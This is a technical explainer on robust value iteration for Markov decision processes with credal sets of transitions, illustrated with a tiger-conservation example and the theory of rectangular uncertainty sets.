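# Robust value iteration over credal sets of transitions

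## What problem does planning against the worst transition solve?

Robust value iteration is an algorithm for planning over many steps when the exact probabilities of each action's outcomes are unknown. It uses a set of candidate probability distributions and rates each action by its expected value under the candidate that is worst for that action. Operations researchers have studied the problem since the 1970s, mainly for decisions based on limited data, and computer scientists now use the method in reinforcement learning and formal verification. The algorithm differs in one step from ordinary value iteration, which assumes the probabilities are known.

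### Planning with known probabilities

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choices with random outcomes. It has finite sets of states and actions. At each step the agent sees the current state $s$, takes an action $a$ and incurs a loss $L(s,a)$. The process then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

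Suppose a conservation group decides each year whether to manage a tiger population, which means protecting it from poachers, or do nothing and spend the money elsewhere. The population has two states, extant and extinct, and extinction is permanent. Managed tigers die out within the year with probability 0.06. For now, assume the group also knows that the probability for unmanaged tigers is 0.08. Each year in the extinct state costs the group 1, whatever it does. In the extant state, a year of managing costs 0.35 and a year of doing nothing costs 0.

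These numbers don't describe real tigers. The losses and the discount factor below are purely illustrative, while the states, actions and extinction probabilities come from an example in infra-Bayesianism, a line of work in AI alignment theory on reasoning with sets of distributions. That example simplifies a model from *When to stop managing or surveying cryptic threatened species* (Chadès, McDonald-Madden and colleagues, 2008), in which managers cannot be sure that any tigers remain. *Partial observability and management of ecological systems* lists the original model as having the same two states but a third action, surveying. For more realistic magnitudes, *Allocating conservation resources between areas where persistence of a species is uncertain* (McDonald-Madden, Chadès and colleagues, 2011) puts the yearly extinction probability of an unmanaged population in Sumatra's Kerinci Seblat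 National Park at 0.088 in a high-risk case and 0.0102 in a low-risk one. Its figures for managed populations under the current budget are all 0.0033 or lower, far below the 0.06 used here.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history of states and actions, and it may randomise. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) points out that such policies are awkward in practice, because long histories are hard to store and a doctor would struggle to explain a treatment chosen at random. The simplest policies are stationary and deterministic: they assign one fixed action to each state. "Manage as long as there are tigers" is an example. In an ordinary MDP with discounted losses, there is always an optimal policy of this kind.

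Discounting is what makes an endless stream of losses add up to a finite number. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and each later step's loss gets multiplied by it once more:

$$L(s_0,a_0)+\gamma L(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2 L(s_2,a_2)+\dots$$

The tiger example uses $\gamma = 0.9$. Since the loss in any year is at most 1, the total discounted loss is at most $1/(1-0.9)=10$. The agent wants the policy with the smallest expected total. Much of the literature maximises rewards instead, but Grand-Clément notes that the choice makes no substantive difference, because a loss is a reward with its sign flipped.

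Write $V(s)$ for the smallest expected discounted total that the agent can achieve from state $s$. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\min_{a}\Big[L(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The bracket adds the immediate loss to the discounted expected loss from the next state onward, and the agent takes the action with the smallest bracket. Because $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, value iteration solves it by repeated updates. The agent starts from any guess, such as zero everywhere, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats until the values stop changing. Updating one state once in this way is called a backup. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) give the corresponding equation for rewards, with a maximum over actions, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey with the same title as Grand-Clément's notes.

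For the tigers, the first pass gives 1 for the extinct state and 0 for the extant one, because doing nothing is free and the initial guess contains no future losses. On the second pass, the extinct state rises to $1+0.9\times 1=1.9$. In the extant state, doing nothing now gives $0.9\times 0.08\times 1=0.072$ and managing gives $0.35+0.9\times 0.06\times 1=0.404$, so the new value is 0.072. The third pass gives 2.71 and about 0.196, and the values then rise until they converge to 10 and about 4.19. Doing nothing gives the lower total on every pass. Managing every year would give an expected total of about 5.78 from the extant state.

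### When the probability is only a range

All of that rested on the 0.08. Suppose that the fate of unmanaged tigers depends on how well the core subpopulations connect with one another. The group's best estimate of the yearly extinction probability is 0.08 if connectivity is 50 per cent and 0.2 if it is 25 per cent. Connectivity is hard to measure directly, and it shifts with the abundance of prey. What the group can defend is that the probability lies somewhere between 0.08 and 0.2. (When poaching is low the population behaves more predictably, which is why managing keeps its single figure of 0.06.)

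To see how much the range matters, we can fix the unmanaged probability at $p$. The expected total cost $V$ of doing nothing every year then satisfies $V=0.9\,[10p+(1-p)V]$, which gives $V=9p/(0.1+0.9p)$. Managing costs 5.78 for any $p$.

| Unmanaged extinction probability | Total loss, doing nothing | Total loss, managing | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 4.19 | 5.78 | do nothing |
| 0.14 | 5.58 | 5.78 | do nothing |
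| 0.20 | 6.43 | 5.78 | manage |

The two actions break even at a probability of about 0.152, well inside the range. A group that picks one probability to get an MDP it can solve is therefore, in effect, also picking the action. The seemingly neutral midpoint leads the group to do nothing and expect a loss of 5.58. If the true probability is 0.2, the expected loss is 6.43, which the midpoint calculation does not show.

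Planning against the worst transition lets the group choose a policy without settling on a single transition probability. The group compares the highest expected loss each policy could have across the range of probabilities. This is 6.43 for doing nothing and 5.78 for managing, so the group manages. If the true probability is 0.08, doing nothing would have been better, but the expected loss from managing is at most 5.78 for every probability in the range.

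The tiger example is artificial, but the difficulty it illustrates is common. Nilim and El Ghaoui observe in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that planners usually have to estimate transition probabilities from data, that the estimates are often poor, and that the optimal policy can be very sensitive to them. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) criticized practitioners for computing the optimal policy as if the estimate were the truth, and warned that performance could suffer badly. Suilen and colleagues describe a similar problem in formal verification, where engineers try to prove properties of a system from a model of it. The full model is often too large to build, so the engineers sample its behaviour, which introduces statistical error.

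A coarse description of the world can also produce ranges, even when there is no shortage of data. The state "extant" covers both well-connected and fragmented populations, which have different prospects. Even a group with a perfect model of each kind would get a set of probabilities for "extant", because the state does not specify which kind of population the group faces.

A Bayesian would put a prior on the unknown probability and average over it. If connectivity is redrawn independently every year, only the average matters, and the group should manage once it puts a weight above roughly 60 per cent on 0.2 (with the rest on 0.08). But the group has no evidence on whether the right weight is 50 or 70 per cent, and those weights lead to different decisions. Nilim and El Ghaoui make the general objection that the Bayesian approach needs the whole prior distribution over transition matrices,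 which planners rarely have. A Bayesian can fairly reply that planning against the worst is equivalent here to putting all the weight on 0.2, and that there is no evidence for that weight either. The case for planning against the worst therefore has to rest on the ceiling and on how much the group cares about having one.

### Credal sets and transition sets

To compute with a range, the agent replaces the single distribution $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ with a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions that expresses what the agent knows without singling one out. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so with finitely many states it always contains a worst distribution, not just a sequence of ever worse ones. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of any two of its members. For example, the distributions that give extinction a probability from 0.08 to 0.2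 form a credal set. A set of only those that give it exactly 0.08 or exactly 0.2 would not be convex, because an equal mixture of the two kinds gives extinction a probability of 0.14.

The transition set $T(s,a)$ is the credal set of possible next-state distributions when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the tiger example, three of the four transition sets contain a single distribution. $T(\text{extant},\text{manage})$ contains only the distribution with extinction probability 0.06, and both sets at the extinct state contain only the distribution that gives probability 1 to remaining extinct. $T(\text{extant},\text{do nothing})$ contains every distribution with extinction probability between 0.08 and 0.2. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which every transition set has one member.

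With a set of distributions, a quantity no longer has one expected value. It has a range of them, and the two ends have names. For a function $f$ of the next state and a credal set $C$, the upper and lower expectations are

$$\overline{E}_C[f]=\max_{p\in C}\sum_{s'}p(s')f(s'),\qquad \underline{E}_C[f]=\min_{p\in C}\sum_{s'}p(s')f(s').$$

Let $f$ be 1 if the unmanaged tigers die out this year and 0 if they survive. Then $f$ has an upper expectation of 0.2 and a lower expectation of 0.08. An agent uses the upper expectation if it minimises loss and the lower if it maximises reward. The identity $\underline{E}_C[f]=-\overline{E}_C[-f]$ converts between them.

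Upper expectations behave less simply than ordinary ones. Let $g$ be 1 if the tigers survive and 0 if they die out, so that its upper expectation is 0.92. Exactly one of the two things happens, so $f+g$ is always 1, yet the separate upper expectations add up to 1.12. The excess comes from using a different distribution for each: extinction is likeliest under $p=0.2$ and survival under $p=0.08$. In general there is no such thing as the worst distribution in a credal set, only the worst one for a particular quantity. An agent that plans with transition sets therefore has to look for the worst member again whenever its estimates of future loss change. (With the tigers the search is trivial, since extinction is always the bad outcome.)

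Requiring convexity is a mild restriction. Suppose the group has only two candidate values, because one ecologist is certain of 0.08 and another is certain of 0.2. The expected value under a mixture is the same mixture of the two expected values, so it lies between them or equals one of them. Adding every value between 0.08 and 0.2 therefore changes neither the upper nor the lower expectation. The same argument works for any list of $K$ distributions and its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the list. A finite transition set is one that comes from such a list, and the tiger example has one with $K=2$.

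Robust value iteration replaces the sum in the Bellman equation with the upper expectation of $V$ over $T(s,a)$. The usual picture is a game in which the agent picks an action, and then an opponent called nature picks the distribution from $T(s,a)$ that is worst for the agent. The robust value of a state is the best total the agent can guarantee from there, whatever nature picks.

### One object under several names

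Researchers have arrived at this construction more than once, using different terms. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated the unknown probabilities as a game and gave solution procedures for the pessimistic max-min case, the optimistic max-max case, in which nature chooses the probabilities that most favor the agent, and a Bayesian version. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, required only that a finite number of linear inequalities, such as "at least 0.08" and "at most 0.2", describe the probabilities for each state and action. One of their procedures was successive approximation, an older name for value iteration.

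*Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) credits the more complete theory to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Both papers had circulated as reports since 2002, and it is a little unclear who did what first. In the 2004 revision of his report, Iyengar grants that Nilim and El Ghaoui were the first to show how to do the computation efficiently for sets built from statistical confidence regions. He also argues that their 2002 report gave a robust Bellman equation without showing that any policy attains its solution. In the short version of their paper, Nilim and El Ghaoui state the result as a theorem and refer to a longer report of January 2004 for the proof. They also note that Bagnell, Ng and Schneider had given the infinite-horizon recursion in 2001, without proof.

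The most recent version is the infra-Bayesian one, called a "supra-MDP". "Supra" refers to the supremum the agent takes over losses, just as "infra" refers to an infimum over rewards.

| Who | Word for what the agent does not know | Form of the set | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satia and Lave | uncertain probabilities | a polytope of transition matrices | max-min, rewards |
| White and Eldeib | imprecise probabilities | linear inequalities for each state and action | max-min |
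| Iyengar | ambiguity | any set of distributions for each state and action | max-min, rewards |
| Nilim and El Ghaoui | uncertain transition matrices | a set of matrices for each action | min-max, costs |
| Infra-Bayesian writers | Knightian uncertainty | a credal set for each state and action | min-max, losses |

"Robust MDP" has become the standard name. The terms in the second column can confuse a reader who moves between papers. Iyengar follows decision analysts in using "uncertainty" for chance with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for chance with unknown ones, whereas most later authors call the sets of possible transition probabilities "uncertainty sets". "Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty.

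Much of the remaining difference between the models is convention. Nilim and El Ghaoui were already minimising costs against a supremum over the set before infra-Bayesianism used the loss form. Assuming convexity also makes no difference in practice, because a finite list of distributions and its convex hull have the same upper and lower expectations and so produce the same backup. Iyengar had called the assumption very restrictive because such a list is not convex.

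Suilen and colleagues define a robust MDP by a set of transition kernels, each of which gives one next-state distribution for every state and action. Such a set can link the probabilities in one state to those in another, as when there are two rival models of an entire park and one of them is correct for every state and action. A supra-MDP cannot represent this link because it gives each state and action its own transition set. This makes it an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP, meaning that nature's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choice at any other.

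## What does one worst-case backup compute?

A worst-case backup starts from the agent's current estimates of the total future loss from every state, written $V$, and produces a new estimate for one state $s$. For an agent that minimises loss, the new estimate is

$$V_{\text{new}}(s)=\min_{a}\Big[L(s,a)+\gamma\sup_{p\in T(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

If the agent maximises a reward $R(s,a)$ instead, and $V$ estimates total reward, the formula becomes

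$$V_{\text{new}}(s)=\max_{a}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{p\in T(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

These are the min-sup and max-inf backups, and each nests one optimisation problem inside another. Lecture slides from PRISM, a software tool for verifying probabilistic systems, call them the inner problem, which finds the worst transition probabilities, and the outer problem, which finds the best action. The inner problem comes first and must be solved once per action, because the agent cannot compare actions until it knows how badly each could turn out.

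### Nature's inner problem

Fix a state and an action. The immediate loss $L(s,a)$ is then a constant, and nature controls only where the process goes next. Its problem is to make $\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')$ as large as possible using a distribution from $T(s,a)$. Since $V(s')$ counts everything from the next step onward, nature will accept a smaller loss next year in exchange for larger ones later. (In Grand-Clément's formulation the immediate payoff can also depend on the next state. It then has to go inside the inner problem, because nature's choice affects it too.)

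For the tigers, write $E$ for the current value of the extinct state and $X$ for that of the extant state. If the extinction probability is $p$, the expected value of the next state is

$$pE+(1-p)X = X+p\,(E-X).$$

This is a straight line in $p$ with slope $E-X$. When extinction has the higher loss, the slope is positive and the worst case is the largest available $p$, which is 0.2 for unmanaged tigers. If the algorithm's initial guess gave survival a higher loss than extinction, the worst case on the first sweep would be the smallest available $p$, 0.08. When the two losses are equal, every $p$ in the range is equally bad.

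Using this calculation doesn't require believing in a hostile opponent. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a thesis on repeated choice with credal sets, points out that the mathematics is that of a zero-sum game, but the "opponent" only represents the agent's aversion to the uncertainty it cannot quantify.

The supremum is always a maximum here because credal sets are closed and, with finitely many states, bounded. The expected value is a continuous function of the probabilities, so it attains its largest value on any such set.

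When there are finitely many states, some extreme point of the credal set always attains the maximum. An extreme point of a convex set is a member that is not a mixture of two other members. The extreme points of the tiger range are 0.08 and 0.2, and those of a triangle are its corners. Every member of the credal set is a mixture of finitely many extreme points, and expected values mix in the same proportions, so a member's expected value cannot exceed the largest of theirs. For a finite transition set, the extreme points of the convex hull all belong to the original set, so the inner problem only requires comparing $K$ numbers.

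Kosoy considers only closed, convex sets because a set and its closed convex hull are equivalent, and PRISM accordingly doesn't require convexity for robust value iteration. In both cases, the hull is taken over the distributions for a single state and action. Taking the hull of a list of complete transition kernels is a different operation, which can preserve links between states.

Nature's choice is almost trivial when there are only two possible next states. An example from PRISM has three. In it, an agent on a small map tries to maximise its probability of reaching a goal. The goal has value 1, and there are no rewards along the way and no discounting. Moving south from the starting state leads to the goal with probability between 0.39 and 0.41, to a neighbouring state with probability between 0.09 and 0.11, and to a state of value 0 with probability between 0.49 and 0.51. The three probabilities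 must add up to 1, so the allowed distributions form a hexagon with six extreme points.

On the first sweep the neighbouring state also has value 0, so nature only needs to minimize the probability of the goal, which it sets to 0.39. How it splits the remaining 0.61 doesn't matter, so every distribution on one edge of the hexagon is equally bad, including the two extreme points at its ends. By the second sweep the neighbouring state's value has risen to 0.46, so giving it probability now raises the expected value. The only worst distribution is 0.39 for the goal, 0.10 for the neighbour and 0.51 for the state of value 0, which gives $0.39+0.10\times0.46=0.436$. The transition set is the same in both sweeps, and the worst distribution became unique because the values changed.

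### The agent's outer choice

Once nature has answered every action, the agent has one number per action:

$$Q(s,a)=L(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in T(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s').$$

The backup returns the smallest expected value over the transition distributions in the credal set. Suilen and colleagues make the order of moves explicit by treating the problem as a game. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the game moves to an extra position labelled $(s,a)$, where it is nature's turn. $Q(s,a)$ is the value of nature's position, and $V(s)$ is the value of the agent's.

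Tossing a coin between two actions, as players of zero-sum games often do, doesn't help the agent here. Grand-Clément shows that when each action has its own transition set, nature can maximise the expected loss of each action separately. The worst case for a coin toss is then the average of the two actions' $Q$ values, which is never below the smaller of the two.

This depends on each action having its own credal set. Kosoy notes that when one credal set governs all the options, a random decision can be strictly better than any fixed one. For example, suppose an urn holds 100 balls, between 40 and 60 of them red and the rest black, and an agent wins 100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn at random. Betting on either colour has a lower expectation of 40. If the agent picks the colour with a fair coin, its expected prize is 50 whatever the urn contains, because fewer red balls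 means more black ones. In the backup, nature chooses from a separate set for each action, so making one action worse never forces it to make another better.

### Losses and rewards

The two backups at the start of this section are one operation with the signs reversed. Moving a minus sign through a minimum turns it into a maximum, and the reverse, so

$$-\min_{a}\Big[L(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big]=\max_{a}\Big[-L(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big(-V(s')\big)\Big].$$

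An agent that maximises the reward $-L$, starting from $-V$, therefore gets the negative of the loss-minimising agent's value at every backup, takes the same actions and faces the same worst distributions. Converting a loss problem into a reward problem requires changing both the outer minimum to a maximum and the inner supremum to an infimum. Changing only the outer minimum makes the agent optimistic instead of cautious.

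Negative rewards are inconvenient when losses lie between 0 and 1, and authors often use the reward $1-L$ to keep everything in that range. Suppose the reward values are $c-V$ for some constant $c$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the constant passes straight through the inner problem:

$$\max_{a}\Big[1-L(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big(c-V(s')\big)\Big]=1+\gamma c-V_{\text{new}}(s).$$

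One sweep changes the constant from $c$ to $1+\gamma c$. It stays the same only if $c=1/(1-\gamma)$, so the limits satisfy

$$V_{\text{reward}}(s)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-V_{\text{loss}}(s).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the constant is 10 at convergence. If both versions start from zero, its value after sweep $k$ is $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1, 1.9 and 2.71 after the first three sweeps. Comparing two programs after only a few sweeps therefore requires this value instead of 10. In reward form, the yearly reward is 0 when the tigers are extinct, 1 when they are extant and unmanaged, and 0.65 when they are extant and managed.

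### The tigers, sweep by sweep

Start from $V=0$ in both states. The extinct state is simple, since nothing can change there: each sweep replaces $E$ with $1+0.9E$. For the extant state the two $Q$ values are

$$Q(\text{manage})=0.35+0.9\,[X+0.06\,(E-X)],\qquad Q(\text{do nothing})=0.9\,[X+0.2\,(E-X)].$$

Both states use the values from the previous sweep.

| Sweep | $E-X$ before the sweep | Do nothing | Manage | New extant value | New extinct value |
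|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.404 | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 0.472 | 0.605 | 0.472 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 2.238 | 0.827 | 0.895 | 0.827 | 3.439 |
| 5 | 2.612 | 1.215 | 1.236 | 1.215 | 4.095 |
| 6 | 2.880 | 1.612 | 1.599 | 1.599 | 4.686 |
| limit | 4.22 | 5.96 | 5.78 | 5.78 | 10 |

Doing nothing wins the first five sweeps by a shrinking margin, and managing wins the sixth. The reason is visible if we subtract one $Q$ value from the other:

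$$Q(\text{do nothing})-Q(\text{manage})=0.126\,(E-X)-0.35.$$

The 0.126 is $0.9\times(0.2-0.06)$, the discounted reduction in the worst-case extinction probability from managing. Multiplying it by $E-X$, the extra loss from extinction, gives the benefit of managing for one year. Managing costs 0.35, so it is worthwhile once $E-X$ exceeds $0.35/0.126$, or about 2.78. $E-X$ is 2.61 after four sweeps and 2.88 after five.

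The early sweeps favour doing nothing because they start with future costs set to zero. Extinction is bad mainly because it adds a cost of 1 every year, and it takes several sweeps for enough of those years to accumulate in the values. Once the choice switches to managing, it doesn't switch back, because each sweep then replaces the difference $D=E-X$ with $0.65+0.846D$, so $D$ keeps growing towards about 4.22.

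The limits follow from setting the old and new values equal. The extinct value solves $E=1+0.9E$, so it is 10. The extant value solves $X=0.35+0.9\,(0.6+0.94X)$, so it is $0.89/0.154$, or about 5.78. The sweeps approach these limits from any starting guess, a general fact that needs its own proof. The last row of the table also gives 5.96 for doing nothing. This is the cost of neglecting the tigers for one year and managing whatever is left of them from then on. It is lower than 6.43, the worst-case cost of doing nothing every year.

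### A fixed number of years

The intermediate sweeps are more than steps on the way to a limit. Each one solves a shorter problem exactly. Let $C_k(s)$ be the smallest discounted total that the agent can guarantee from state $s$ with $k$ decisions left, and set $C_0(s)=0$. Then

$$C_k(s)=\min_{a}\Big[L(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in T(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,C_{k-1}(s')\Big].$$

This is backward induction. With one decision left, the agent takes the action with the smallest immediate loss. With two left, it knows the loss from the last decision in each state, so it can choose the best action for the decision before it, and so on back to the present. The formula is the same as the worst-case backup, so $C_k$ is the result of $k$ sweeps from zero. A group with a three-year plan whose tigers are still alive can guarantee an expected discounted total loss of at most 0.472, but no smaller bound.

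The best action now depends on how much time is left. Read from the bottom up, the table shows that the group should manage when at least six years remain and do nothing when five or fewer remain. Under a twenty-year plan, it protects the tigers for fifteen years and then stops, because a late extinction would add too few years of cost to justify managing. This happens because the objective gives no weight to what happens after year twenty. If the group cares about those later years, it can start from a final cost instead of from zero. With $C_0(\text{extinct})=10$ and $C_0(\text{extant})=0$, managing is the best action in every year, including the last.

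Grand-Clément points out that a rule that depends on the time left becomes stationary if each period gets its own copy of the states. "Extant with three years left" and "extant with ten years left" are then different states, each with one fixed action, and the finite-horizon problem becomes a special case of the infinite-horizon one.

The term $L(s,a)$ has to appear at every step. The infra-Bayesian presentation of supra-MDPs prints the recursion without it and without discounting. There $C_1(s)$ is the smallest immediate loss, and each earlier value is the minimum over actions of the worst expected later value. That recursion computes the expected loss in the final step alone, although the stated goal is the discounted total. The difference can change the decision. With two years to go and living tigers, the printed recursion gives 0.06 for managing and 0.2 for doing nothing, which favors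 managing because the immediate loss of 0.35 is left out. The full recursion gives 0.404 for managing and 0.18 for doing nothing, which favors doing nothing.

Backward induction also lets nature choose again at every step, even when the process returns to the same state. PRISM illustrates the effect with the task of reaching a goal in exactly two steps. Taking one particular action twice succeeds with probability $p_1(1-p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the values of one uncertain probability at the first and second steps, and both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If nature can change the value between steps, the worst case is $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. If the value is unknown but constant, the worst case is $0.4\times0.6=0.24$. Another course of action guarantees a success probability of 0.2. Backward induction therefore picks this alternative, although repeating the first action has the better guarantee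 when the value is constant. For the tigers, both assumptions give the same worst case, because 0.2 is the worst probability every year.

### The optimistic backup

Replacing the inner maximum with a minimum gives a backup in which nature helps the agent:

$$V_{\text{new}}(s)=\min_{a}\Big[L(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in T(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

This is the min-inf backup. For rewards it becomes max-sup, the optimistic case that Satia and Lave treated alongside the pessimistic one. For the tigers, the helpful choice is always 0.08, so managing reduces the extinction probability by only 0.02. Managing would be the better action only if $E-X$ exceeded $0.35/0.018$, about 19.4, but two values can differ by at most 10. The group therefore does nothing on every sweep, and the extant value converges to 4.19, the same as in the ordinary MDP with a known probability of 0.08.

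Optimistic planning is hard to defend for an agent that worries about its model, but the optimistic values are useful because, together with the worst-case values, they bound the optimal loss under every fixed model in the set. To see why, pick any transition kernel whose distributions all come from the transition sets, and run ordinary value iteration on it from the same initial guess as the optimistic and worst-case calculations. For each state and action, the expected value under the kernel lies between the smallest and largest expected values over $T(s,a)$. Taking the minimum over actions preserves that order. So does the next sweep, since raising a backup's inputs can never lower its output. The ordinary values therefore stay between the optimistic and worst-case values on every sweep and in the limit.

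For the tigers, the bracket runs from 4.19 to 5.78. The lower end is the optimal loss for a model in the set with an unmanaged probability of 0.08, and the upper end is the optimal loss for any model in the set where that probability is high enough to make managing the better action.

This holds beyond the example. The distributions that are worst under the robust values, one for each state and action, form a single kernel. The robust values satisfy the Bellman equation of the ordinary MDP with that kernel, so they are its optimal losses. The same construction with the most favourable distributions works for the lower end. The bracket applies to an agent that knows the model and acts optimally in it. A fixed policy can do worse than the upper end. For example, doing nothing every year has a loss of 6.43 if the probability is 0.2.

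## When may the worst case be chosen separately for each state and action?

Together, the worst distributions for each state and action form one transition kernel, and the robust values describe a real worst case only if nature can choose that kernel. If one unknown quantity, such as the amount of prey, affects the probabilities in several states, the separate worst cases might require prey to be scarce in one state and plentiful in another. The agent would then plan for a combination it already knows is impossible.

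### Restrictions on nature

Let $\mathcal P$ be the set of transition kernels that the agent considers possible. Nature picks a kernel from $\mathcal P$, and the shape of $\mathcal P$ determines how much nature's choice of transition probabilities for one state and action limits its choices for the others.

The set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is the Cartesian product of the transition sets:

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{(s,a)}T(s,a).$$

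Nature can then choose any member of each transition set, and the result is always a kernel in $\mathcal P$. The set is s-rectangular if $\mathcal P=\prod_s\mathcal P_s$, where each member of $\mathcal P_s$ contains one distribution for every action in state $s$. Nature's choices in different states are still independent, but within a state, the distribution chosen for one action may restrict the choices for the others. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. In a general set, the choices can depend on each other in any way, including across states.

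The term "rectangular" comes from geometry. In a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, a point's horizontal position does not restrict its vertical position, as it would on a diagonal line. Grand-Clément gives a test based on the same idea. A set of kernels is s-rectangular exactly when combining any two of its kernels, by using one in some states and the other in the remaining states, always gives a kernel in the set.

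The tiger example passes every such test because only one of its four transition sets has more than one member. If poor connectivity also raised the extinction risk of managed tigers, the two risks would rise and fall together, and the set would be only s-rectangular. If the model had separate states for a northern and a southern population that depend on the same unknown amount of prey, the transition probabilities in different states would be linked, and the set would not be rectangular in either sense.

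When the uncertainty comes from data, whether the set is (s,a)-rectangular depends partly on how the modeller bounds the error. Giving each state and action its own margin of error around the estimated distribution makes the set (s,a)-rectangular. A single limit on the total error in the whole kernel does not, because a large error in one state leaves less error allowed in the others.

### Joining the separate worst cases

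Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that under (s,a)-rectangularity the backup computes the true worst case. Let $V^*$ be its fixed point, the values that a sweep leaves unchanged. (Discounting ensures that there is exactly one.) Let $V^{\pi,P}(s)$ be the expected discounted loss from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$ and nature uses kernel $P$. Then, for every state,

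$$V^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{P\in\mathcal P}V^{\pi,P}(s).$$

The minimum covers all policies, including those that randomise or depend on the whole history.

The proof has two halves, and only one of them needs independence. The half that doesn't shows that the agent can guarantee $V^*$. Let $\pi^*$ take, in each state, an action that attains the minimum in the backup of $V^*$. Whatever distribution $p$ nature uses from $T(s,\pi^*(s))$,

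$$L(s,\pi^*(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')V^*(s')\le V^*(s).$$

Applying this inequality $n$ times shows that the expected loss over the first $n$ steps, plus $\gamma^n$ times the expected value of $V^*$ at the state reached, is at most $V^*(s)$. The $\gamma^n$ term vanishes as $n$ grows, so the expected total loss of $\pi^*$ is at most $V^*(s)$. This argument only requires each distribution to lie in its own transition set, so it still holds if constraints linking states restrict nature further, or if nature picks a new distribution at every step.

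The other half shows that the agent can't guarantee anything better. For each state and action, let $P^*(\cdot\mid s,a)$ be a member of $T(s,a)$ with the largest expected value of $V^*$. By independence, $\mathcal P$ is a product, so nature may use the kernel formed by these separately chosen distributions. If nature uses $P^*$, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, and $V^*$ solves its Bellman equation. No policy, with or without memory, has an expected loss below $V^*(s)$ in that MDP, so every policy's worst case is at least $V^*(s)$.

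Grand-Clément points out that, as a result, the order of moves does not matter, although the player who moves second in such a game usually has an advantage. Even if nature announced $P^*$ before the agent chose a policy, the agent couldn't get below $V^*$. He also notes that $P^*$ need not be the worst kernel for every policy, since it depends on $V^*$.

The argument holds even if the transition sets aren't convex. The corresponding theorem for s-rectangular sets requires convexity and uses a different backup, in which the agent may randomise over actions.

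### One probability in two places

A small example shows what goes wrong when independence fails. From state A, a process moves to state B with probability $p$ and otherwise stops without loss. From B, it incurs a loss of 1 with probability $1-p$ and otherwise stops without loss. Each state has only one action. The agent knows that $p$ is either 0.2 or 0.8 and that it is the same in both states. (The process lasts at most two steps, so we can leave out discounting.)

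The expected loss from A is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 for both $p = 0.2$ and $p = 0.8$. A high $p$ makes the process likely to reach B but makes B fairly safe, and a low $p$ does the reverse.

The backup works backwards from B, where the worst value is $p=0.2$ and the expected loss is 0.8. At A the worst value is $p=0.8$, so the result is $0.8\times0.8=0.64$, four times the true worst case. It requires a kernel with $p=0.8$ at A and $p=0.2$ at B, which the agent knows can't occur.

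| What nature may choose | Worst $p$ at A | Worst $p$ at B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| one shared $p$, either 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.2 or 0.8 | the same | 0.16 |
| one shared $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| a separate $p$ for each state, either 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| a separate $p$ for each state, between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 |

The table also shows that replacing the list with its convex hull is safe when $p_A$ and $p_B$ are chosen separately, but not when they must share one value $p$. With separate probabilities, the expected loss is $p_A(1-p_B)$. This is linear in each probability when the other is fixed, so the maximum is at the ends of the ranges, and adding the values in between doesn't change it. With a shared probability, the loss is $p(1-p)$, which peaks in the middle. The hull of the two complete kernels includes that peak, which raises the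 worst case from its true value of 0.16 to 0.25.

The backup gives 0.64 in all four rows because it handles each state separately. A list and its hull therefore have the same backup even when their true worst cases differ.

The guarantee still holds when the risk is overstated, because the first half of the proof still applies. But overstating the risk can lead to a bad decision. If the agent could avoid starting in A by accepting a loss of 0.3, it would do so when using the backup, even though the expected loss from A is only 0.16.

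This gap affects any algorithm that works with a list of complete kernels. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, build such a list by repeatedly adding a kernel that is bad for the current policy. They note that the list is not rectangular, even when it comes from a rectangular set. Letting nature mix the kernels across states and actions can lower the value for their reward-maximising agent but cannot raise it.

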